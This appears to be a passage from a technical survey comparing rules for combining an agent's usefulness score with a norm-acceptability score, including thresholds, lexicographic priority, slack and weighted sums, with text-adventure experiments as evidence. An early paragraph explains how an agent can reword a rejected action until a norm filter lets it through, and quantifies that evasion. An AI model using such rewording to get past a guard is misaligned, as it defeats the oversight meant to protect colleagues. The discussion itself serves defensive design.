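The three guarded systems stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but only one got the work done. Putting ToolSafe's guard into TRIAD's loop barely helped, so the gain seems to come from using a guard whose feedback can include what to change. That guard was also trained differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the training. Sun and colleagues also didn't test breaches of etiquette. Feedback such as "ask her before you look" would probably help an office agent more than "rejected", but that is a guess.

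Letting an agent propose again after a rejection gives it more chances to get a bad action approved. Suppose a norm model catches a certain bad action 70% of the time, depending on the wording. If the errors are independent, an agent that can describe the action in five different ways will get it past the filter with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Al Nahian and colleagues' classifier misjudged violent actions under one set of descriptions but not under two others. An agent that keeps rewording its plan until something passes is searching for a description that the filter misjudges, even if nobody intended it to. A designer can reduce the risk by having the guard compare each new proposal with the ones it has already rejected.

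### The Jiminy Cricket experiments

The fullest test of a threshold is still the one in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which used 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling everything morally significant in the games. Trespassing and lying got a 1 on their severity scale of 1 to 3. With these labels, the researchers could count an agent's morally significant actions exactly, without relying on the model meant to restrain it.

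In the CALM agent, GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote candidate commands, and a second network learned their Q-values from the game's points. Each agent played every game from five starting points spread along an expert's route, for a total of 125 experiments per method, with up to 100 actions per episode. An episode's immorality is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent won.

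The norm model was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained on the everyday morality part of ETHICS. It was not very good at telling immoral actions from innocent ones. The researchers tested it on 100 candidate actions generated at each step of the expert routes, and its AUROC was 72.5%. This means it gave a randomly chosen immoral action a worse score than a randomly chosen innocent one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

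They set the cut-off at 0.39 because this flagged 10% of the innocent actions, but they don't state what share of the immoral ones it caught. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 72.5% would mean it caught about a third. They also chose the cut-off using labels from the games they tested on, although a single number can't leak much information from those labels into the test.

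| Agent | Immorality per episode | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Threshold, penalty of 10 | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Same classifier, penalty of 10 times its raw probability | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Threshold with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward penalty of 0.5 for flagged actions | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty with perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The threshold made the agent considerably less harmful and barely lowered its score. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it reduced immorality by 64%, but their table shows a 39% reduction (from 3.13 to 1.90). They also report an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, although their per-game figures show an improvement in 22.

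The effect was uneven across games. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. These two games account for just over half of the total reduction. In the other 23 games combined, immorality fell by about a quarter.

The threshold agent did less harm than the ordinary one at every episode length. The researchers checked this because stopping the ordinary agent sooner might have given the same result. Most of the points came early in an episode, while immorality built up at a nearly constant rate, so a shorter episode has a better ratio of points to harm. The threshold agent also did less harm at every stage of training, which matters if an agent learns in a place where its mistakes affect people.

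### Why the cruder signal worked better

Surprisingly, the agent in the third row of the table, which used the raw probability of immorality, did more harm and won fewer points than the agent that used a yes-or-no judgment, even though the raw probability contains more information. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two combining rules. Subtracting 10 times the probability of immorality ranks actions exactly as a weighted sum with w = 10/11 does, because the norm score is one minus that probability.

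Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the result to noise, and a small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the classifier gives "open the window" an immorality score of 0.05 and "take the lamp" 0.25. Both actions are harmless, and their scores differ only because of the wording. Under the threshold, neither is penalized because both scores are below 0.39. Under the graded penalty, the first is penalized by 0.5 and the second by 2.5. The gap of 2 makes taking the lamp about seven times less likely relative to opening the window, even if the player needs the lamp. Most candidate actions at most steps are harmless, so small errors like this one frequently distort the agent's choices.

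This explains the lost points better than the extra harm, which probably had a second cause as well. For a flagged action, the graded penalty is never larger than the threshold penalty, because a probability can't exceed 1. An action that the classifier scores at 0.5, for example, loses 10 under the threshold but only 5 under the graded penalty. The comparison therefore changes both the shape of the penalty and its strength. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 20 would have restored the strength, but it would also have doubled the noise among harmless actions. The researchers used a multiplier of 10 throughout, so it isn't known how well a graded penalty does at its best setting.

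The case for the threshold thus depends on how accurate the norm model is. Ignoring small differences in the score helps if they are mostly noise, but they would be worth keeping if the model were more accurate.

### What the low completion rate hides

With perfect labels, immorality fell by 96% and completion by only 0.16 percentage points. But the agents were not very skilled. None averaged even 4% of the available points, while an agent choosing at random among the same kind of candidates got 0.88%. The agents mostly wandered around the early rooms and did pointless damage there, which a filter can easily remove without affecting the task. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from these results that good behaviour barely reduces completion and that only a better norm model is missing.

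Later in the games, the task itself requires harm. The expert routes contain few unnecessary immoral actions, yet they average 14.12 on the immorality scale, and 17.2% of their point-earning actions are immoral. A strict filter would repeatedly block an agent good enough to follow such a route. These experiments provide very little evidence of how much a strict filter would reduce usefulness in that situation, where the choice of combining rule matters most.

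Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining immorality of 0.13 to situations that the agent could not avoid. This fits how the penalty works, because if every command on the list was immoral, the penalty cancelled out and the agent took one of them anyway. A filter with "wait" as its fallback might have removed most of the remaining immorality.

Current models could support a much harder test. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same collection of games without any game-specific training. GPT-5 passed 37.8% of the games' checkpoints on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers replaced the games' points with their own checkpoints and allowed 500 steps.

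Phan and colleagues also measured harm, using the original labels. GPT-5's harm score rose from 17.2 without hints to 21.8 with them, while that of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 18.7 to 17.2, even though its progress nearly doubled. More progress therefore didn't always mean more harm. But they didn't test a filter or any other combining rule, and how much progress a threshold would cost an agent that can play well is still unmeasured.

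### Changing what the agent proposes

A threshold can only filter the candidates it is given. Ammanabrolu and colleagues intervened one step earlier with their agent, GALAD. They trained its candidate generator on records of other games, weighted by Delphi's scores. The trained generator is about a hundredth of Delphi's size and doesn't need Delphi during play.

They ran GALAD and the threshold agent five times each in almost the same set of games. Their harm measure counts every harmful act equally, so its values are lower than those above. When they weighted the acts by severity, the threshold agent scored 1.98, close to the original 1.90.

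| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold agent | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| Threshold agent with a better generator | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a threshold | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with a perfect-label threshold | 0.45 | 3.52% |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49% |

GALAD had higher completion and 15% lower harmfulness than the threshold agent. The 25% reduction that Ammanabrolu and colleagues report is in harm per percentage point of completion.

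For the second row, the researchers gave the threshold agent a generator trained on more data, which was better at proposing commands that the games accept. They kept the classifier and cut-off the same. Completion rose slightly, and harmfulness rose by 46%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that the added data was biased towards harmful behaviour. Whatever the reason, a filter that misses a certain share of bad actions lets more of them through when the agent proposes more of them. An agent that passes a safety test with one language model may therefore do more harm after the model is upgraded, even if the filter doesn't change.

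Ammanabrolu and colleagues use the other rows to object to the whole approach. They argue that adjusting an agent's values or rewards makes task performance compete with social norms, which gives the agent the difficult job of pursuing both at once and adds noise to its training. They think it is easier to teach the agent in advance what not to do. Adding a threshold to GALAD did make it slightly worse on both measures, and adding a reward penalty made it much worse.

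Perfect labels reduced GALAD's harmfulness from 1.26 to 0.45, while a threshold based on a small version of Delphi left it at 1.33. Both used the same rule, so the failure to reduce harm came from the norm model. If the conflict between usefulness and social acceptability were the main problem, the threshold should have done badly even with perfect labels.

The objection is stronger for completion. The threshold lowered GALAD's completion from 3.76% to 3.52% with perfect labels and to 3.54% with Delphi's, so better labels didn't recover the loss. That loss, roughly 6% of GALAD's points, seems small given that the threshold removed nearly two thirds of the harm.

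The reward penalty may have done poorly because of its size rather than because reward penalties work badly in general. Ammanabrolu and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to how unacceptable the action seemed, with a weight of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a flat 0.5 for flagged actions, and their agent's score did not drop.

GALAD doesn't remove the conflict between usefulness and acceptability, either. If the only way to win some points is to steal, a generator that never proposes stealing misses those points, just as a filter would. But the decision is then built into the generator, where an operator can't see it or change it without retraining. An operator can adjust a cut-off in a settings file, which is an advantage for an office agent that has to follow different rules for different clients. A designer can also use a better-behaved generator with a filter behind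 it.

In the last row, an agent trained to prefer what Delphi rejects did far more harm than GALAD and won fewer points, so behaving badly didn't lead to a higher score in these games. But this agent, too, was playing only the easy early parts.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm at a single step does little harm if the agent has another good option, but false alarms add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, all of them acceptable, and the filter wrongly bars each one with a probability of 10%, the rate that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. If the errors are independent, the filter allows all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it blocks about two out of three such tasks.

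| Chance of a false alarm at each step | 5 steps survive | 10 steps survive | 50 steps survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the classifier's errors are independent. If all ten steps are the same kind of action in similar words, the classifier will probably be right about all of them or wrong about all, and the chance of finishing is closer to 90%. The agent then fails completely at one kind of task and has no trouble with others, which is easier to notice and repair.

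Having alternatives helps even more. If the agent has two acceptable ways to take each step, and the filter has an independent 10% chance of barring each, it loses both only 1% of the time and can complete all ten steps 90% of the time. This may partly explain why the threshold agent lost so few points in the text games. The 10% rate also covers all innocent candidates, and the filter may have barred the commands a player needs at a different rate.

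Most actions an agent proposes are harmless, so most alarms may be false even when the false-positive rate seems low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate actions are bad, and the filter flags a third of the bad ones and 10% of the rest. It then raises about 105 alarms, of which about seven are justified. A user who has to review them all will soon stop reading carefully.

Recent guards for working agents have the same drawbacks, although they screen for security risks rather than socially unacceptable actions. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on a guard for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in tasks that mixed ordinary work with steps planted by an attacker. With the guard, the agent completed the ordinary work 42.0% of the time, down from 49.0%, and it refused something harmless in 19.3% of cases. But the share of tasks in which it did everything right, including handling the planted steps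 correctly, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The guard therefore raised the agent's success rate only if hijacked tasks count as failures.

Better training can reduce the usefulness lost to a hard threshold. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *StepGuard* that some existing guards block too many harmless actions while others miss too many dangerous ones. They trained their own guard on pairs of episodes that are identical up to one decision and then differ in whether the next action is safe. They gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was currently judging less accurately. In two test environments, the guard reduced successful attacks by 77% and the agent's usefulness by 2.8 percentage points on average.

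A stricter cut-off lets fewer bad actions pass but makes more good tasks fail, and a looser one does the reverse. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a designer who picks 0.5 because it is the midpoint has not considered.

### Everything on one side of the line counts the same

A threshold doesn't account for how far above or below it an action scores. In the calendar example, it ranked emailing the whole team above asking the colleague because the task score was 0.10 higher, and it would have done the same for a difference of 0.001. Below the threshold, norm scores of 0.49 and 0.01 have the same effect, so the filter can't help an agent choose the less unacceptable of two actions that both fail.

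*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a language model's answer only needs to be harmless enough, and that raising its harmlessness score beyond some point gains nothing people care about. This leaves the model free to be more helpful. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people often settle for an option that is good enough on one measure while they pursue another.

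*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) offers some evidence that a hard threshold can ignore differences in safety score above the cut-off without making answers less safe. The share of safe answers rose steeply as the score approached the cut-off, then levelled off at about 90%.

About one in ten answers above the cut-off was still unsafe, and if the plateau is real, raising the cut-off wouldn't have lowered that share. The finding is also about harmful text, and whether norm scores for actions level off in the same way probably depends on what they measure. If a score is a classifier's confidence that nothing is clearly wrong, actions scored 0.8 and 0.95 may well be equally acceptable. If it is the share of colleagues who would approve, 15 fewer people in every hundred would approve of the action scored 0.8, and an agent that ignores this difference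 will annoy them for trivial gains.

Among the actions it flags, a hard threshold mainly loses differences in severity, because it treats a murder and a rude remark alike. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated their experiment with a threshold on the score of a classifier trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. Total immorality was higher than with the ordinary classifier, at 2.44 against 1.90, but the rate of the most serious acts (severity 3) was lower, at 0.040 per episode against 0.054. Someone who mainly wants to prevent killings might prefer the second filter despite its worse total. The threshold can't reflect that preference, so a designer who cares about severity has to put it into the norm score or use separate filters, with a stricter cut-off for serious kinds of harm.

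### Limits per action and limits per task

So far, the limit has applied to each action separately. A limit can also apply to the total over a whole task, which permits different behaviour.

Reinforcement learning has standard forms for limiting total cost and for limiting the cost of each step. In a constrained Markov decision process, every action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. In the state-wise version, which Zhao and colleagues survey, the cost of every step has to stay at or below a limit w. Their example is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is over a stable surface, however many steps it has already held the glass safely.

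A hard threshold limits the risk of each action separately, so it can still allow many violations over a whole task. Suppose the norm scores are well-calibrated probabilities that an action is acceptable, and the cut-off is 0.5. Each action that passes may have up to a 50% chance of being unacceptable, so the expected number of violations in a ten-step task can be as high as five. This holds whether or not the steps are independent, because expected values add. To keep the expected number at 0.5, the ten actions would need an average norm score of 0.95.

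The problem is clearest with small impositions. One reminder to a colleague about a meeting might have a norm score of 0.8 and pass the threshold. If the norm model is given only "I send a reminder", the tenth reminder that afternoon gets the same score and also passes. A limit of one expected violation per task would stop the agent after the fifth reminder, since each one adds 0.2 expected violations.

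A limit on the total has the opposite weakness. Because it applies to an expected value, good behaviour in some tasks can offset bad behaviour in others. An agent limited to an average of 0.1 violations per task could commit none in 99 tasks and ten in the hundredth. If it read a colleague's private messages in that last task, the colleague would be harmed even though the agent stayed within its limit. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) contrasts limits on expected performance with limits that hold in every run. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) adds that some researchers limit a high percentile of the total instead of its average, and that this still allows certain situations to be unsafe.

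*FISAR* (2020) describes how to turn a limit on single actions into a limit on the total, by counting violations over a task of fixed length. If the permitted total is zero, no run can contain a violation, so the limit works like a filter on single actions. A higher total lets the agent commit some violations, and it can choose to do so where it gains the most.

Budgets are harder to use with a language model agent than filters are. Partway through a task, the agent would need to estimate how many awkward actions the remaining steps will require, or it may use up its budget on a minor convenience and have none left for an urgent interruption. A running count is a simple approximation. An office agent could use a filter for things it should never do to a colleague, such as opening her private calendar, and keep a count of reminders and interruptions, which become objectionable only when there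 are too many.

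## When does putting norms strictly first differ from a threshold?

A hard threshold ignores differences in norm score among the actions that pass, while lexicographic ordering ranks the action with the higher norm score first, however small the difference. The term "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match.

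### The case for strict priority

People who favour strict priority think that no amount of usefulness should justify violating a norm. If a rule gives reading a colleague's private messages only a finite penalty, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, and an agent that overrates the value of its own task will read them too often.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a ranking of moral requirements in which an agent must satisfy the higher ones before it considers the lower ones. A robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee should disobey if obeying would break the higher requirement not to kill. The paper also proposes ranking moral principles in a language model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) above anything a user asks for. It concedes that strict priority becomes much harder to apply when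 instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. Every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, so a robot that put minimizing that risk strictly first would never drive.

Some goals, such as those in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, differ in kind and not just in degree. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) argue in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for such goals without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a less important one first.

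### Why the task score is almost never used

Strict priority works well when many actions tie on norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer in a 50 km/h zone, with a parking spot nearby. The taxi has learned two values for each action, its expected reward and its expected number of violations.

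| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

Putting norms first rules out stopping and speeding. The two lawful speeds tie at zero violations, so the taxi takes the one with the higher reward, which is 50.

*Springdrift* (2026), which presents software for running language model agents over long periods, also sorts norms into distinct levels. A norm at a higher level overrides one at a lower level, and within a level "required" outranks "ought", which outranks "indifferent". If two norms are compatible, both stand. The system compares norms and doesn't score candidate actions, so it avoids the difficulty that continuous scores create.

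Continuous scores hardly ever tie. Suppose an agent has four candidates whose norm scores are independent and evenly spread. If the norm model gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, two or more candidates share the top rating about 19% of the time. If it gives one of 100 equally spaced scores, they share the top score about 2% of the time. A classifier's output can take far more than 100 values, so the agent would practically never use the task score.

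In the calendar example, declining scores 0.04 higher than asking the colleague, a difference that could easily come from the wording of the descriptions. If declining or waiting is an option at every step, the agent may never do anything else.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a secondary criterion is useful only if the main one has several equally good solutions. Their test, noughts and crosses, has many such solutions because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Their program put the result first and the length of the game second. Against opponents that made some random moves, it won in about 3.3 steps on average, compared with about 4.2 for a program that learned from the result alone.

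Strict priority can make an agent useless, but it doesn't always. Skalse and colleagues tested lexicographic agents with some tolerance for near-ties. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time, one of their agents was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. Two others, which learned the same priorities by a different method, were about as safe as most of the competing agents and earned the most reward.

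These reinforcement learning agents also had an advantage over a language model agent that scores one action at a time, because their violation scores included an action's expected consequences. A norm model given only "I interrupt her meeting" might score it below "I wait", even if waiting means the agent has to cancel on a client an hour later. Alcaraz raises a similar problem with systems that permit or forbid single actions, because a small violation now can prevent a worse one later.

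Even a strict agent that predicts violations well can follow the rules in an unwelcome way. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi world, waiting carried no penalty until a passenger was on board. The taxi learned to wait until evening, when an exception to the speed limit applied, and then drive fast. This violated no norms, so strict priority did not rule it out.

### Putting the task first

The agent can also rank actions by task score first and use the norm score to break ties. This would suit someone who wants the agent to be considerate only when that doesn't make it less useful. With continuous task scores, however, ties are just as rare, so the norm score rarely affects the choice. In the calendar example, the agent opens the colleague's private calendar because that action has the highest task score, 0.90.

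Allowing some loss of usefulness changes the result. If the agent treats every action within 0.35 of the best task score as tied, opening the calendar, asking the colleague and emailing the team all remain, and the norm score selects asking the colleague. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used lexicographic preferences with such an allowance to reduce harmful side effects that an agent's designers had not foreseen. The agent used feedback to learn a penalty for these side effects.

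A task-first order seems reasonable for choosing a polite way to do something harmless. It protects privacy poorly, because the option involving the private calendar ranks first again whenever no other candidate is nearly as useful.

The order of priorities can depend on the situation. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) planned routes for a car that could drive itself on main roads. The planner put travel time first if the driver was alert. If the driver was tired, it put reducing manual driving effort first, and chose longer routes on which the car could take over. An office agent could likewise put norms first when private data is involved and the task first when it is choosing between two polite emails.

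### Capping the norm score

One repair is to ignore differences in acceptability above a cut-off c. The agent replaces each norm score n(a) with the smaller of n(a) and c, then applies lexicographic ordering as before. All actions that score at or above c now tie on norms, so the agent ranks them by task score.

Gábor and colleagues introduced the idea with the example of a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other. A donkey that put preventing theft strictly first would guard both plates until it starved. They therefore put eating first, but only up to the amount the donkey needs to stay alive. Among the plans that provide that much food, the donkey picks the one that loses the fewest plates. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same kind of cap to rank a car's objectives.

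With a cut-off of 0.5, the norm scores in the calendar example become:

- A (open her private calendar): 0.30
- B (ask her): 0.50
- C (email the whole team): 0.50
- D (decline): 0.50

B, C and D tie, and C has the highest task score, so the agent emails the team. A hard threshold of 0.5 gives the same result, as it always does when at least one candidate passes.

The two rules differ only when no action meets the threshold. A filter then needs a fallback, while the capped rule picks the most acceptable of the failing actions. If the only candidates are opening the colleague's private calendar (norm score 0.30) and reading her private messages (0.05), an agent using the capped rule opens the calendar, though most employers would prefer it to stop.

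The capped rule is more useful when stopping isn't safe, as with a car in moving traffic. If the agent can always decline, and declining always passes the threshold, the capped rule and the threshold are identical.

The capped rule still has the tie problem below the cut-off. If two failing actions have norm scores of 0.31 and 0.30, it picks the first even if that action is useless and the second would solve the problem. Alcaraz makes a more basic objection that the choice of cut-off can be somewhat arbitrary, which applies equally to a hard threshold.

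### Allowing slack

The other repair treats nearly equal norm scores as equal. The agent finds the best norm score on the list, keeps every candidate whose norm score is within a set distance (the slack) of it, and chooses the one with the highest task score. A slack of zero gives strict lexicographic ordering.

In the calendar example, a slack of 0.05 makes asking the colleague tie with declining, and asking wins because it is more useful. Any slack from 0.04 to just under 0.39 gives the same result.

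People use slack for two purposes, and the right amount depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues mainly use it to absorb small errors in learned values. Their proof that the agent ends up with the right priorities requires the slack to be smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions. Alcaraz also wants to keep an agent from rejecting an action scored 0.998 because another scored 0.999. For a norm model, a designer could measure how much the score changes when the same action is described in different words, and set the slack to about that much.

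Wray and colleagues use slack to permit real trade-offs. They consider a strict order too rigid because it can't accept a tiny risk in return for a large saving. Alcaraz also tested a larger slack, in a taxi world where cutting across a small piece of pavement avoided a long detour. With a slack of one violation, the taxi took the shortcut and earned more reward than the strict taxi, which didn't take it.

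Anyone who holds that usefulness should never justify a violation has to reject this second use. The slack limits how much acceptability the agent can give up at each step, but within that limit the agent will give it up for even a trivial gain in usefulness.

The losses can also add up. If norm scores are calibrated probabilities, a slack of 0.36 at each of ten steps allows up to 3.6 more expected violations than always choosing the most acceptable action. Wray and colleagues show that if an agent weights each step's reward γ times as much as the previous step's, a slack of η at every decision leads to a total loss of at most η / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the slack at one decision.

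Their driving example allowed a slack of ten seconds in expected travel time. Most drivers could say whether that is too much, but a slack of 0.36 in a norm score is much harder to judge, especially if nobody has settled whether the score measures confidence, approval or mildness.

### When an option nobody chose changes the choice

A fixed cut-off is the same for every list of candidates, but slack is measured from the highest norm score on the list, so the lowest score it accepts can rise or fall as the list changes. The table shows the effect of a slack of 0.36 as candidates are removed from the calendar example.

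| Candidates on the list | Best norm score | Lowest score accepted | Candidates that tie | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.99 | 0.63 | B, D | B: ask her |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.59 | B, C | C: email the team |
| A, C, D | 0.99 | 0.63 | D | D: decline |
| A, C | 0.60 | 0.24 | A, C | A: open her calendar |

With all four candidates, the agent asks the colleague. Without the option to decline, it emails the whole team instead. Economists would say the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice.

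The reason is that, with slack, two candidates can each tie with a third on norms without tying with each other. In pairwise comparisons, asking beats declining and emailing the team beats asking, because each pair ties on norms and the task score decides. But declining beats emailing the team, because their norm scores are 0.39 apart, too far to tie. These preferences are circular, so an agent that eliminates candidates in pairs could end up with any of the three, depending on the order in which it compares them.

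The change is hard to defend, because the agent can still ask the colleague, and losing the option to decline doesn't make emailing everyone more considerate. People might forgive a blunter approach if declining is impossible because the meeting has to happen today, but if that urgency matters, it should change the scores. The third row of the table is also hard to defend. The agent declines when the colleague can't be reached, though that is when most people would find it easier to excuse an email to the team.

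For a language model agent, this often seems to be due to chance, because the model might propose declining on one run and not on the next. The agent would then act differently on the same request for no reason a user could see. Slack also makes an agent more permissive when its list is poor. In the last row, it opens the private calendar even though emailing the team has twice the norm score.

Slack makes more sense when the environment fixes the options. The roads determine the fastest route across a city, so "within ten seconds of the fastest" means the same thing on every run. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. A fixed cut-off could then be impossible to meet or far too easy.

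Some ways of setting the slack make the problem worse. Alcaraz suggests making it a percentage of the gap between the best and worst values on the list. With 40% in the calendar example, the lowest accepted norm score is 0.71, and the agent asks the colleague. Adding a fifth candidate that nobody would consider, with a norm score of 0, lowers that minimum to 0.59, and the agent emails the team instead, which is less considerate.

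A designer can easily avoid this. One way is to always include declining on the list with a norm score of 0.99, which keeps the lowest accepted score between 0.63 and 0.64 and makes the slack rule almost exactly a hard threshold. Another is to round the norm scores, which Skalse and colleagues mention as a way to create tolerance. If scores are rounded to the nearest quarter, asking the colleague and declining both score 1 and emailing the team scores 0.5, so the agent chooses to ask the colleague with or without declining on the list. But rounding creates arbitrary boundaries, since it separates 0.87 from 0.88 and treats 0.88 and 0.99 as tied.

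### Why strict priority doesn't fit into one number

Many systems need a single score for each action, for example to train a model or to pass a ranking to another program. A hard threshold can provide one. If task scores run from 0 to 1, the system can return the task score for actions that pass and −1 for those that fail.

Strict priority over two continuous scores can't be expressed as a single real number for each action. The standard proof goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in the 1950s. Suppose some function did give every action a real number in the right order. For each possible norm score, take a useless action and a useful one with that norm score. The useful one must get a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two. Every action with a higher norm score must get a number above the whole gap, so the gaps for different norm scores never overlap.

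Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as norm scores between 0 and 1. But fractions can be numbered in a list (first, second, third and so on), while the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't, so no such function exists.

The capped version has the same problem below its cut-off, where norm scores still have strict priority. Slack has a different problem because it can produce circular preferences, which no single score can reproduce, even for three actions.

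Computers store scores with a limited number of digits, so strict priority is still possible in practice. The simplest method is to sort by norm score and use the task score to break ties. If the system has to return one number, it can round the norm score to two decimals and add 0.005 times the task score. The task score adds at most 0.005, which is too little to offset a difference of 0.01 in the norm score. In the calendar example, declining gets 0.99025 and asking gets 0.953.

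This is a weighted sum with a weight of about 0.995 on norms. The weight has to rise as the rounding gets finer, because smaller differences in the norm score must still outweigh the largest difference in usefulness. With unlimited precision, no weight below 1 is high enough, and a weight of exactly 1 ignores usefulness even when norm scores tie.

A fixed weight also fails if the order of priority changes with the situation. Wray and colleagues constructed a four-state example in which one objective came first in two states and the other came first in the other two. The right choices required a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first objective in one pair of states, with ties broken in the right way, and exactly 2/3 in another pair. An office agent that puts norms first for private data and the task first for routine emails could face the same problem, and would have to identify the kind of case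 before combining the scores.

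## What does a weighted sum trade, and who sets the price?

A weighted sum trades acceptability for usefulness at a constant rate set by the weight w, whereas strict lexicographic ordering never gives up acceptability, however large the gain in usefulness. One point of norm score is worth w / (1 − w) points of task score, and this ratio is the price. At w = 0.2 the ratio is 0.25, so an action that scores one point lower on norms can still rank first if it scores more than 0.25 points higher on the task.

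In the calendar example, opening the colleague's private calendar scores 0.30 higher on the task than asking her, but 0.65 lower on norms. The agent opens the calendar as long as one point of norm score is worth less than 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 points of task score, which means w is below 0.32. Declining scores 0.04 higher on norms than asking, but 0.55 lower on the task, so it ranks first only when one point of norm score is worth more than 0.55 / 0.04 = 13.75 points of task score, which means w is above 0.93.

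| Weight on norms | Price of one norm point, in task points | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | A: open her calendar |
| 0.32 | 0.46 | switches from A to B |
| 0.50 | 1 | B: ask her |
| 0.80 | 4 | B: ask her |
| 0.93 | 13.75 | switches from B to D |
| 0.95 | 19 | D: decline |

The agent makes the same choice across most of the range of w and then changes abruptly. In this case, raising w from 0.31 to 0.32 stops the break-in, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 makes no difference.

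A weighted sum makes sense if every norm violation carries the same penalty, measured in task successes. Suppose the task score is the probability of success and the norm score is a calibrated probability that the action is acceptable. The expected value of an action is then its task score minus the penalty times (1 − norm score), and a weighted sum ranks actions in the same order. Unlike the product rule, this doesn't assume that usefulness and acceptability are independent, because expected values add whether or not the two are related.

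But the agent still gets full credit for a success that wrongs someone, minus the penalty. Like a hard threshold, the penalty accounts for the severity of the wrong only if the norm score does.

A high enough weight on the norm score works like a veto. If task scores run from 0 to 1, two actions can differ in usefulness by at most one point. At w = 0.8, a norm-score deficit of more than 0.25 outweighs that full point, so no gain in usefulness can make up for it. The calendar's deficit is 0.65, so even a perfect task score would not put it ahead of asking.

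### Actions that no weight selects

Candidate C, emailing the whole team, is Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't appear in the table because no weight ranks it first. It ranks above opening the calendar only when w is above 0.40, and above asking the colleague only when w is below 0.22.

A graph with norm score on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis shows why. Candidates with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and w sets how steep the line is. The winner is the first candidate the line touches as it slides in from the top right. At C's norm score of 0.60, the segment joining A and B is at a task score of 0.76. C's task score is 0.70, so C lies below the segment, and the line touches A or B first whatever the value of w.

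Engineers often vary the weights to map out the Pareto-optimal options. Das and Dennis (1997) examined the weaknesses of this practice in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, and Shah and Jeewa (2025) measured how many options it can miss in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. Their agent steered a submarine towards one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures were farther away, and each step lost the agent a point, so all ten were Pareto-optimal. Shah and Jeewa trained the agent with 11 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and repeated the experiment ten times. Using the weighted sum, the agent found only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and a distant, valuable one. The solutions in between lay below the line joining the extremes, as C does.

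Missing C may not be a loss if only average scores matter. An agent that opened the calendar 54% of the time and asked the colleague 46% of the time would have the same average norm score as C and a higher average task score, 0.76. But it would break into the calendar in more than half of cases, so it wouldn't suit someone who wants a moderate action every time.

The omission matters more when the extremes are worse. Suppose the agent can read the colleague's private messages (task score 0.95, norm score 0.05), ask her manager (0.45 and 0.50), or decline (0.05 and 0.99). As w rises from 0.48 to 0.49, the weighted sum switches from reading her messages to declining. It never selects asking the manager, even though many people would consider that the sensible compromise.

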